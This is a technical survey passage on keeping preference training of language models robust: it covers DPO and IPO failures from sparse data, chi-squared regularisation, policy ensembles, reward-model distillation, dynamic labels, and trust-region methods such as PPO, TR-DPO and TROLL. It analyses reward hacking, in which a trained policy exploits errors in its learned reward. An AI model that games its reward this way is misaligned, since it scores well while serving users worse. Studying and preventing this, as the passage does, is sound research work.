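*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two types of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward it has learned. In type I, a poor response that the data barely cover wins by luck, and the policy starts producing it. In type II, a good response that the data barely cover loses by luck, and the policy stops producing it.

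Suppose that A and B are equally good, C is worse by a reward of 1, and the reference model gives each a third of the probability. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times and split evenly, but they compare A with C only once. Under Bradley-Terry, C has a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the DPO loss keeps falling as C's probability rises towards 1. IPO with τ at 0.1 stops earlier, but it still multiplies the odds of C over A by 148, which gives C 98.7 per cent of the probability. The 1,000 comparisons between A and B don't prevent this, because they constrain only the ratio between those two responses.

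For type II, suppose response C is better than the others by 1 and the reference model already gives it a probability of 80 per cent. C loses its only comparison 27 per cent of the time, and when it does, IPO cuts its probability to 2.6 per cent.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that a dataset of any size can have this problem. In their type I theorem, rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best response is well covered, yet DPO and IPO lose more than 0.15 of reward with a probability of at least 10 per cent. The 10 per cent is the product of 0.37, roughly the chance that a response expected to appear once in the data appears exactly once, and 0.27, the chance of a wrong label. The policies in the theorem can't make any response more than 2.7 times as likely as another, so the harm doesn't depend on extreme probabilities.

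### Covering one policy or every policy

Theorists measure how well data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = average of π(y)/data(y) over responses y sampled from the policy π

Here data(y) is the probability of y under the distribution that supplied the comparisons. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 under that distribution, a policy that always produces A has a coefficient of 2, and one that always produces C has a coefficient of 1,000. The number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to the coefficient.

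The stronger coverage condition requires a small coefficient for every policy that training could produce, while the weaker one requires it only for the policy the developer hopes to match. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the known guarantee for DPO in a form that depends on the largest coefficient of any policy.

For language models, the difference is enormous. Suppose the reference generated the data. A policy that samples only from the best twentieth of the reference's responses has a coefficient of 20, however long the responses are. A policy that always gives one particular 200-token response, where each token has a probability of 0.5 under the reference, has a coefficient of about 10^60. The stronger condition requires the data to cover that policy even if it is useless, while the weaker one can leave it out, provided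 that the training method avoids policies the data cover poorly.

### From log z to z + log z

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build such a method in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Let z be π(y)/ref(y), and suppose that the reference generated the data. A reward fitted to those data is fairly accurate on the reference's responses, but the policy may favour others. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

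average reward error under π ≤ √(C(π) × average squared error under the reference)

The coefficient therefore limits how much errors in the learned reward can harm the policy. KL is a poor substitute because it can be small when the coefficient is large. In the earlier example of a policy that gives 5 per cent of its probability to a one-in-a-million response, the KL is only 0.49, but the coefficient is about 2,500.

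The coefficient equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (z − 1)² over the reference's responses. Huang and colleagues add this divergence to the usual KL penalty. For any penalty of the form β × average of f(z) under the reference, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(y) = β f′(z) + a constant for the prompt

For KL, f(z) is z log z and its derivative is log z + 1. For chi-squared, f(z) is ½(z − 1)² and its derivative is z − 1. Together they give z + log z. The constant cancels when Bradley-Terry compares two responses, as it does in DPO, so the loss on a pair is

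−log sigmoid(β[z(w) + log z(w)] − β[z(l) + log z(l)])

Huang and colleagues also clip the margin at twice the assumed reward range. They keep the KL term because chi-squared alone can push a probability to exactly zero, and then the reward can't be recovered from the policy.

The table shows the z that corresponds to a given reward divided by β, ignoring the constant.

| Reward divided by β | z under KL alone | z under chi-squared plus KL |
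|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 7.9 |

The method makes large increases in a response's probability roughly proportional to the reward instead of exponential in it, but hardly changes large decreases. Because it restrains only the increases, Rashidinejad and Tian's type II theorem applies to it for β up to 1.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which this caution helps. Each dataset has 100 comparisons, and the reference model gives a safe response a probability of 0.5 and two rare responses 0.005 each. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner can only find out which is which from data. About 13 per cent of datasets contain neither rare response. If the learner then guesses wrong, DPO with a β of 0.1 gives the worthless response 60 per cent of the probability,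 and the average reward falls from 0.26 to 0.20. The chi-squared method gives the worthless response 3 per cent and the safe response 93 per cent, and the average reward rises to 0.47.

Rashidinejad and Tian object that the policy here changes the probability of responses that appear in no comparison, which gradient training wouldn't do if each response had its own parameter. The objection is weaker for neural networks, because their responses share parameters and training does change the probability of responses outside the data.

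### What the chi-squared guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that the policy's reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most the order of

√(C × log|Π| / n)

where C is the comparison policy's coefficient, |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent and n is the number of pairs. The formula leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The proof assumes that the reference sampled both responses, that labels follow Bradley-Terry with bounded rewards, and that the network can represent the best policy for the new objective. It also assumes a β tuned to C. Without that knowledge, the bound grows with C instead of √C.

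The theorem also assumes that the implicit rewards of any two responses, compared or not, differ by no more than a fixed amount. This rules out policies that concentrate probability on an uncompared response, but ordinary training of a network can still produce them because the clip in the loss acts only on recorded pairs. If the winner and loser both become much less likely, z is close to zero for each, and the loss, like DPO's, does not control which other responses gain the lost probability.

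The chi-squared method's assumption that the starting model generated the responses seems to matter in practice. Rashidinejad and Tian trained Llama-3-8B models on two sets of prompts and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. When the starting model had generated the responses, the chi-squared method did about as well as DPO, scoring 42.1 and 44.3 per cent against DPO's 40.9 and 44.2. When the responses came from other sources, it did much worse than DPO, scoring 11.1 and 13.2 per cent against 18.5 and 22.5.

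*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to corrupted labels by replacing the log loss with a squared loss on probabilities. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a likelihood term to DPO gives the same guarantee only if the set of possible policies is convex, which is not true of language models.

### Looking for disagreement between policies

PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, uses disagreement between policies trained on different comparisons as a sign of uncertainty. It doesn't require information about where the responses came from.

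1. Split the comparisons into several parts that don't overlap.
2. Train a policy on each part with a version of DPO that asks for slightly smaller margins.
3. Rescale each policy's probabilities by its average log-ratio to the reference on the responses in the other parts.
4. Give each response the lowest of its rescaled probabilities, then normalise.

Suppose the data are split into two parts and C's lucky win is in the first. The policy trained on the first part gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The second part has no comparisons involving C, and its policy stays at the reference probability of one third for each response. The first policy gives A and B 0.3 times their reference probability, so rescaling divides its probabilities by 0.3, giving 0.33, 0.33 and 2.67. The lower of the two policies' values is then one third for every response, so the lucky win has no effect.

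The rescaling is essential here. Without it, the lowest values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.33, and C gets 62.5 per cent after normalising, more than the 56.7 per cent it would get from averaging the two policies. In most real datasets, a prompt rarely appears in more than one part, so there is little to base the rescaling on. Barla and colleagues ran their large experiments with a faster version that takes the minimum token by token and omits the rescaling. This version may protect less against a single misleading label than the full method.

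A test of the theory used three responses, where the second has an average reward of 1.5 and the others 1. The responses appear in the data with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. When the reference model had the same probabilities, PEPO and the chi-squared method both beat DPO. In another version, the reference model gave the third response a probability of 0.9995 and the others 0.00025 each. PEPO still found the best response, given enough data. DPO favored poorly covered responses because their rewards were overestimated. The chi-squared method discounted the high estimate for the best response, because the reference model rarely produced it, and chose a worse one.

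More data alone would not fix this excess of caution. Even if the average rewards were known exactly, the best policy under the chi-squared objective at the β used (0.001) would give the best response only about 12 per cent of the probability, compared with nearly all of it under KL alone.

In their language model experiments, Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compare each policy's answers with those of its starting model. The table gives win rates at each method's best epoch.

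| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| Chi-squared | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 69.7% | 72.4% |

DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off if it used enough policies (three for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models). The runs used only one random seed, and choosing the best epoch on the benchmark itself probably inflated every method's win rate. The results are therefore better evidence that PEPO avoids the sharp drop than of how large its lead is.

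### Distilling a family of reward models

Uncertainty can also enter through separate reward models. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy to reproduce its differences:

distillation loss = (r(A) − r(B) − m)²

where m is the policy's margin of A over B. If the reward model puts the difference at 1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1, even when the pair has only one label. The pairs used for distillation need no labels at all, so a developer can add responses that annotators never compared.

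A single reward model may still be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues use several. They seek the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference across these models. In practice, they minimise the smallest distillation loss among the models plus a small penalty on the KL divergence from reference to policy. This favours the model that requires the policy to move least from the reference.

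The worst-case objective and the practical loss can differ when the models disagree. Suppose one model's estimate of the difference between A and B is +1 and another's is −1. The worst-case objective is highest when the policy keeps the reference's odds, because a move in either direction is harmful by one model's estimate. The practical loss, with its small penalty, is lowest near one of the two targets, so minimizing it can still shift the odds of a tied pair in an arbitrary direction, though only by a limited amount.

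Fisch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a deliberate length bias. They relabelled the pairs using a reward model whose labels they treated as correct, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary was preferred in 20 to 80 per cent of pairs, depending on the set. The family consisted of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. When the longer summary was preferred in at most half the pairs, every method that used distillation beat DPO and IPO, and using the family generally worked best. When it was preferred in more than 60 per cent, distilling a single reward model worked best.

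The family of reward models worked because its members had different biases. A family made of checkpoints from one reward model's training run brought no gain. A developer therefore has to suspect the right bias before building the family, as with tie training on edited attributes. On a helpfulness dataset with no added bias, the family beat the starting model in 65.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 65.6 per cent for a single distilled reward model and 64.2 per cent for DPO, so most of the small gain over DPO came from distillation itself. Where numerical ratings are available, Viano and colleagues report that combining them with the recorded labels works better than distilling the ratings alone.

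### Labels that give way

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for type II is to let a label change during training. Let d be the policy's log-odds of winner over loser, and suppose that every annotator chose the same winner. Their dynamic label l starts at 1 and moves towards the value at which the gradient is zero:

rate of change of d = α × μ × (l − sigmoid(d))

rate of change of l = −γ × (l − sigmoid(d))

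Here α is the learning rate, μ is the share of the comparisons that involve this pair, and γ sets how fast the label moves toward the preference implied by the policy. If the pair is rare, the label reaches that preference before the policy has changed much, whereas if the pair is common, the policy reaches the label first.

Because the same bracket drives both changes, d and l move in a fixed proportion, and training settles where

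d = starting d + (αμ/γ) × (1 − sigmoid(d))

Starting from even odds, d settles at 0.05 when αμ/γ is 0.1, at 1.6 when it is 10 and at 3.4 when it is 100. The rule keeps a rarely compared pair close to the starting model, whether chance favoured the better or the worse response. The analysis treats each pair in isolation. In a dataset where every pair appears once, μ is the same for all pairs, so the protection has to come from the network changing faster on pairs that resemble many others.

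Rashidinejad and Tian combine dynamic labels with POWER, their remedy for type I. The practical form of POWER averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a likelihood term for the winner. They prove that it finds the best policy in their type I example if the likelihood term is strong enough, but not in the type II example. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO, a loss that also averages over tokens and has no reference model, does not measure coverage.

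| Method | HelpSteer2, existing responses | UltraFeedback, existing responses | HelpSteer2, model's own responses | UltraFeedback, model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 23.7% | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

Dynamic labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points in all four settings, which is the clearest evidence that they help. The larger gains over DPO are harder to credit to caution, since SimPO also beat DPO in three of the settings. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the full method scored between 0.6 points below and 7.1 points above the starting model, while SimPO scored 1.0 to 13.7 points below it. Preventing such losses is closer to the purpose of caution than raising the win rate is.

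### What caution costs

In the opening example, the single label is right 73 per cent of the time, so a method that ignores it misses an improvement more often than it prevents an error. Caution is worth more when the reference model is already good. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly, following the label with IPO raises the average reward by 0.07, counting both right and wrong labels. If it already gives the best response a probability of 80 per cent, following the label lowers the average reward by 0.06.

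Too much caution leaves the policy where it began. Fisch and colleagues warn that a very rich family of reward models keeps the policy at the reference, since at least one model in the family will rate any given change as worse. PEPO trains each of its policies on less data, and adding more policies lowered the win rates of both 7-billion-parameter models.

PEPO needs few extra resources for training. With four policies on four processors, an epoch took 0.90 hours instead of 3.61 on one, for about the same total computation. The policies also share one frozen network, each adding only a small set of weights. Generation takes more computation because every token needs a pass through each policy. Answering and judging the 805 AlpacaEval prompts on one A100 processor took about 1.25 hours with the token-level version and about 80 hours with exact sampling from the full rule. PEPO also doesn't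 produce a single checkpoint that a developer could train further. Distillation needs a reward model, but that model scores the training pairs only once.

None of the guarantees gives a useful bound for a neural network. Counting every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters makes log|Π| about 11 billion, so with 60,000 pairs the chi-squared bound exceeds the range of rewards. PEPO's theorem covers only problems with a separate parameter for each response. Its bound grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. Even for one prompt with three responses, the theorem requires 19 policies to keep the chance of failure at 5 per cent, while the experiments used two to four. POWER's guarantee allows general reward models and data from other sources, but it assumes that training solves the optimization problem exactly.

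The theory still helps in choosing a method. If the reference model generated the responses, its probabilities help show which responses the data cover well, so the chi-squared loss is worth testing against DPO. If other models generated them, those probabilities can be misleading, and a small ensemble or dynamic labels are better supported. A developer who can afford new labels can instead improve coverage directly by having annotators compare more responses from the reference model.

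## Limiting each step with a trust region

Comparisons of a policy's own responses can become outdated during training, because the policy may stop giving those responses. A trust region limits how far the policy may move from a recent version of itself before the developer collects new data or updates the reference.

### Why a step is reliable only near its data

Suppose a model answers medical questions and can put a warning at the start of an answer, at the end, or both. An answer with exactly one warning earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. The model adds each warning independently 10 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.18.

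In these samples, a warning at the start usually helps, because 90 per cent of the answers have none at the end. A warning at the end also usually helps, because 90 per cent have none at the start. An algorithm that estimates the two effects separately and adds them makes the following predictions.

| Chance of each warning | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
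| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.46 | 0.18 |

The error is twice the square of the change in probability, so it is negligible for a small step. For the largest step, the algorithm predicts a reward above the maximum possible, but the true reward does not improve.

Reinforcement learning for language models relies on predictions of this kind. For each sampled token, the algorithm computes a ratio, the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. It then predicts

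gain = average of [reward × sum over tokens of (ratio − 1)]

where the average is over responses from the old policy. The formula leaves out the way in which a change to one token alters the value of changing another. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on the resulting error:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − 2R × T × (T − 1) × D²

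R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and T is the maximum number of tokens in a response. D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions in any context. This distance is the share of probability that moved from some tokens to others. If R is 1 and T is 200, D must be about 0.001 to keep the error term below 0.1. No practical method is that strict, so the theorem explains why small steps are safer but doesn't give a usable value for D.

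### From TRPO to PPO

Trust region policy optimisation, or TRPO, which Schulman and colleagues proposed in 2015, turns this reasoning into a constrained problem:

maximise the predicted gain, subject to distance(old policy, new policy) ≤ δ

The distance can be total variation or KL divergence. TRPO needs second-order information about how the distance changes with the parameters, which makes it hard to use on large networks.

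Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, followed in 2017 and needs only ordinary gradients. Let r be the ratio for a token and A its advantage, an estimate of how much better the token or response is than average. PPO maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of it. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once r reaches 1.2, so the token no longer contributes a gradient. If r has fallen to 0.7 instead, the gradient remains and pushes the probability back up. GRPO keeps this clipping but computes the advantage by comparing several responses to the same prompt, without a separate network to predict rewards.

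### Why clipping is a loose limit

Whether PPO clips an update depends on the ratio for the sampled token, which can be a poor guide to how much the distribution has changed. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so PPO with an ε of 0.2 allows the change, although 19 per cent of the probability has moved to other tokens. Another token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. PPO clips this update because the ratio is 100, although less than 1 per cent of the probability has moved.

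The limit also applies to each token separately. If every token in a 200-token response has a ratio of 1.2, PPO clips none of them, but the probability of the whole response has risen by a factor of about 7 quadrillion.

A token's probability ratio can move outside the clipping range, because clipping removes only that token's own gradient and gradients from other tokens can still change the shared parameters. Clipping also has no effect on the first update on a new batch, however large the learning rate, because every ratio normally starts at 1.

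Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with the change in the sampled token's probability. Their method, divergence PPO (DPPO), blocks updates that would push the probability further once that change exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it would block the move from 0.99 to 0.80 but allow the move from 0.0001 to 0.01.

They also looked for the updates that make training unstable, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems it was known to be able to solve. Without a trust region, training collapsed even at very low learning rates. Blocking only the updates that had lowered the probability of a token in a badly rewarded response by more than 0.5 was enough to prevent the collapse. These made up at most 0.5 per cent of all updates.

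This could also happen in preference training, although the rewards in the experiment came from checking answers. A flipped label penalises the better response, which is often already likely under the model, so it can cause an unwarranted update of the same kind.

### Moving the reference in DPO

DPO has no old policy that produced the data, because its pairs are fixed. It measures movement from the reference instead, so a developer can create something like a trust region by updating the reference during training. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, propose two ways to do this and call the method TR-DPO. The soft update blends the parameters of the two models after every training step:

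reference ← α × policy + (1 − α) × reference

The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps:

reference ← policy

Copying the policy into the reference model resets every margin to zero and every pair's weight to one half. Gorbatovski and colleagues see this reset as the main benefit. The DPO loss flattens as margins grow, and they suspect that this makes it hard for a policy to recover once its preferred responses have started to lose probability. Updating the reference restores the curvature of the loss.

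Resetting the reference also removes a restraint on drift. With a fixed reference, a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows, but each copy restores the weight, so training on the same label can move the policy further. Soft updates can have an even stronger effect. If α is 0.6 and the policy moves steadily in one direction, the reference trails it by only about two thirds of a training step. Margins then stay close to zero, and the learning rate limits the movement more than the reference does. At best, TR-DPO limits how far the policy moves between reference updates, because its loss does not measure the total distance from the original model.

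Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested TR-DPO on Rafailov and colleagues' toy problem, which has 27 possible sequences, and ran it 100 times. DPO moved some of the probability to sequences outside the data, while both versions of TR-DPO made those sequences less likely and the preferred sequence more likely. The problem's single label is correct, so the result doesn't show what happens when a label is wrong.

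They then trained Pythia models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (HH) and on the TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 compared 500 responses from each TR-DPO model with those of a DPO model, and could declare a tie. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that TR-DPO won and lost.

| Model size | Update | HH, won and lost | TL;DR, won and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | Soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4, 32.4 | 46.4, 41.8 |
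| 2.8 billion | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.8, 36.8 | 47.4, 42.0 |
| 6.9 billion | Soft, α = 0.6 | 35.0, 40.6 | 40.0, 47.8 |
| 6.9 billion | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.6, 37.4 | 49.4, 41.0 |
| 12 billion | Soft, α = 0.6 | 40.0, 36.0 | 43.8, 45.0 |
| 12 billion | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.4, 34.2 | 42.0, 45.6 |

TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of the twelve comparisons. The difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of these results could be due to chance.

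The gains were larger with Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback prompts. For the base model, standard DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 18.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 per cent with soft updates and 27.7 per cent with hard updates. For the Instruct model, the win rates were 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8 per cent, respectively. Soft updates helped IPO even more, raising its win rate on the base model from 14.4 to 29.5 per cent. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the standard DPO and IPO scores from an earlier paper whose set-up they had replicated, so small differences between the two sets of runs may account for part of the gains.

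They also varied β and measured how quality changed with the KL divergence from the original model. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. At higher KL, DPO's ratings fell while TR-DPO's held up better, and TR-DPO reached its best ratings further from the original model than DPO did. A moving reference can therefore limit the loss of quality as a model moves away from the original, but it doesn't keep the model closer to it.

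### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer trains a policy for nine rounds and uses each round's policy as the next round's reference. Two responses are equally good, but an unreliable label shifts the log-odds between them by 1 in every round. The trust region allows each shift because it multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

If the direction of each shift is random, the shifts partly cancel and typically total 3, the square root of nine, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. If the same error recurs in every round, the shifts total 9 and the odds are about 8,100 to 1. Both policies stay within the same limit in every round.

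Even a slight bias eventually matters more than chance. If each shift favours the longer response with a probability of 60 per cent, the average shift is 0.2 per round. After nine rounds the bias contributes 1.8, less than the typical random total of 3. The two are equal after about 25 rounds, and after 100 rounds the bias contributes 20 and chance about 10.

A penalty on distance from the original model, by contrast, pulls the odds between two equally good responses back towards their starting point. The rewards are equal, so they don't counteract this pull. Suppose the penalty undoes half of the accumulated shift before each new shift of 1. The total from random shifts then typically settles at about 1.2, or odds of 3 to 1, and the total from a repeated error settles at 2, or odds of 7 to 1. If the reference model is updated every round, the shifted odds become the new starting point, so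 the penalty doesn't undo the earlier shifts.

Repeated errors are the more realistic case for TR-DPO when training makes several passes over the same pairs. A wrong label in a fixed dataset is wrong in every pass, and it pushes the policy in the wrong direction again each time after the policy is copied into the reference model.

### Noise in iterative DPO

*TPMM-DPO* measured how errors carry over when each round's policy becomes the reference for the next. Its experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, fine-tuned on preferred responses from HH. The first round of DPO used human comparisons. In later rounds, the current policy wrote new responses and a reward model labelled them. In every round, the researchers flipped a set share of the labels at random.

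The paper's remedy is to use a merged model as the reference. The parameters of the merged model are a weighted average of those of all policies so far, including the one before preference training:

merged = w₀ × model₀ + w₁ × model₁ + … + w_t × model_t

The weights are positive and sum to one. A short optimisation sets them so that the merged model favours the labelled winners, and an extra term keeps the weight from concentrating on a single model. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred each policy's responses to those of the fine-tuned starting model. The first round is the same for both methods.

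| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Ordinary, round 2 | Ordinary, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

Ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round with clean labels, but with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, its win rate peaked in the second round and then fell by 1.8 points. That drop could be due to chance on a test set of 1,000 prompts, but the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts fell more, from 57.4 to 51.1 per cent.

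The last two rows fit the nine-round example. When half of the labels are wrong, they favour neither better nor worse responses overall, and quality barely changed over three rounds. When 70 per cent are wrong, they favour worse responses overall, and the losses grew in each round. But a steady win rate doesn't rule out arbitrary drift between equally good responses, because such drift doesn't affect quality.

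Merging helped at every flip rate, but it also added 6.9 points in the third round with clean labels, so most of its benefit may have little to do with noise. Merging may help partly because the merged reference lags behind the latest policy. If each round moves the parameters by the same amount in the same direction, an equal average of the starting model and the two later policies is one round behind the newest policy.

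With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, learned weights gave a third-round win rate of 68.4 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent for equal weights. Without the term that spreads the weights, the learned weights tended to settle on one model, and the win rate was 63.0 per cent. In the same comparison, rDPO reached 65.9 per cent, so correcting for label noise gave much of the same improvement. The learned weights also depend on the noisy labels, so a consistent labelling error can influence the choice of reference.

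### Recent designs and what they bound

Trust region preference approximation, or TRPA, combines a fixed reference with a limit on each step. Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, use rules to sort a model's responses into four levels. The lowest level is for responses in the wrong format and the highest for correct answers in the right format. A pair consists of two responses to the same prompt from different levels, and the loss is

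loss = DPO loss with a fixed reference + λ × KL(old policy, new policy)

The second term penalises large steps without forbidding them. Su and colleagues prove that if the penalty uses the square root of the largest KL on any prompt, improvement on the old policy's samples carries over to the new policy's samples. The loss they use in practice has the average KL over prompts, without the square root. At a KL of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times the KL, so for small steps the practical penalty is much weaker than the one in the theorem.

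TRPA avoids picking an arbitrary winner when responses tie. If all responses to a prompt are correct, it treats each as a winner and leaves out the loser's term. If they all share a lower level, it treats each as a loser. This works because ties and good answers can both be identified by rules, which is much harder for open-ended responses.

On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, TRPA raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 19 to 94 per cent. Not all of this gain came from the trust region, because TRPA also uses a larger β when the winner is a correct answer, and without that feature its final accuracy was lower than GRPO's.

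Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, limit the KL divergence for each token. When the new next-token distribution is too far from the old one, their method replaces it in the objective with the closest distribution inside the limit. The replacement has the form

projected ∝ old^(η/(1 + η)) × new^(1/(1 + η))

with η just large enough to satisfy the limit. Take the token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, assume that only one other token is possible, and set the limit to 0.05. The new distribution has a KL of 0.43 from the old one, so TROLL projects it to 0.945 and 0.055. PPO would have left the original change alone.

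Unlike clipping, the projection lets a token outside the limit keep contributing a gradient. The guarantee applies only to the projected distribution, so the network's own output can still lie outside the limit. Becker and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the network towards the projection. To save memory, the method keeps at most 64 candidate tokens per position, and usually 5 to 10 cover 99.999 per cent of the probability.

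Compared with clipping, TROLL generally improved success rates by 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 points in code generation. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, clipping reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate to zero, while TROLL reached 71 per cent on held-out problems. The method has no fixed reference, so the model can still drift over many permitted steps.

The "differentiable trust region" of Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, gives an even weaker guarantee. It replaces PPO's clipped objective with a loss on the log-ratio of each token:

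loss = [max(0, a − s × log r)]²

Here s is +1 if the advantage is positive and −1 if it is negative, and a is a target of 0.2. The gradient fades to zero as the token approaches the target, whereas PPO's gradient stops abruptly. Rane and colleagues state that neither loss puts a hard limit on how far the policy can move.

They trained a reward model on HH preference comparisons and used it to train a 1-billion-parameter model, with three seeds per method. The new loss raised PPO's average reward score from 0.195 to 0.500 but lowered GRPO's slightly, from 0.488 to 0.457. At the end of training, the average absolute log-ratio per token between the current policy and the one that had produced the batch was 0.3 to 0.5 for both PPO versions and mostly between 5 and 13 for both GRPO versions. A log-ratio of 5 means a token's probability changed by a factor of about 150, although clipping nominally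 begins at a factor of 1.2.

Rane and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, because their PPO and GRPO runs differed in several ways. Their GRPO set-up is also badly suited to near-ties. It compares two responses at a time and divides the difference in their scores by the standard deviation of those scores, which cancels the size of the difference. A pair whose scores differ by 0.01 therefore gets as strong an update as one whose scores differ by 3. The reward model ranked only 60 to 61 per cent of pairs correctly even on its training data, so many of these updates probably pushed the model in the wrong direction.

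Elastic trust regions, or ETR, allow larger steps where the signal seems stronger. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, replace GRPO's fixed clipping range with

ε = 0.2 + 0.1 × tanh(A) + 0.1 × 4p(1 − p)

where p is the share of sampled responses to the prompt that are correct. When half of the responses are correct, the advantages are about +1 and −1, so the range is about 0.38 for a correct response and 0.22 for an incorrect one. ETR raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition from 71.3 to 79.0 per cent, and on the harder AIME 2025 from 22.8 to 25.4 per cent. It keeps GRPO's KL penalty to a fixed reference.

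Applying the formula directly to preferences could be harmful. In mathematics, a success rate of 50 per cent means that the model can learn a lot from comparing its right and wrong answers. If p were instead the share of annotators who chose one response, 50 per cent would indicate a tie or a real disagreement, and ETR would allow the largest bonus in those cases. Zhang and colleagues note that they haven't tested the method on open-ended tasks.

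Other designs account for a token's position. A change early in a response alters the context for everything after it, so *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets tighter limits on early tokens and adds a budget for the change accumulated so far in the response. This budget covers one response within one update, not drift over all of training.

The next table summarises what the main methods limit and what kind of data their developers tested them on.

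| Method | What it limits | Fixed reference in the objective | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO | Distance from a recent copy, indirectly | No | Preference pairs labelled by people and models |
| DPPO | Change in each sampled token's probability | No | Mainly mathematics, also preference data through a reward model |
| TRPA | Average KL from the previous policy, by a penalty | Yes | Logic puzzles and mathematics |
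| TROLL | KL for each token, in the objective | No | Mathematics and code |
| *OR Else* loss | Each token's own push, with no hard limit | Yes | Human preferences through a weak reward model |
| ETR | Ratio for each token, by variable clipping | Yes | Mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers |

DPPO's preference tests used two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. On both, DPPO raised the reward model's score faster than GRPO did, and to a higher level. A higher score could mean better responses or more exploitation of the reward model's errors. The smaller model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that at least some of the gain was an improvement by another judge's standard too.

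### A fixed reference, a moving one, or both

A fixed reference is safer than one updated during training when labels are noisy, comparisons are few, or training makes several passes over the same pairs, because only the fixed reference measures drift from the original model. A developer using DPO with a fixed reference still needs to stop training early or limit the margins.

A moving reference makes more sense when the original model often prefers the worse response and the labels are reliable enough to correct that preference. It also suits training that collects fresh comparisons in each round, because random errors may then cancel out. A developer can reduce the risk of carrying errors forward by moving the reference only after a separate judge confirms that the new policy is better. Merging in earlier models is another option, but the evidence for it comes from one small model.

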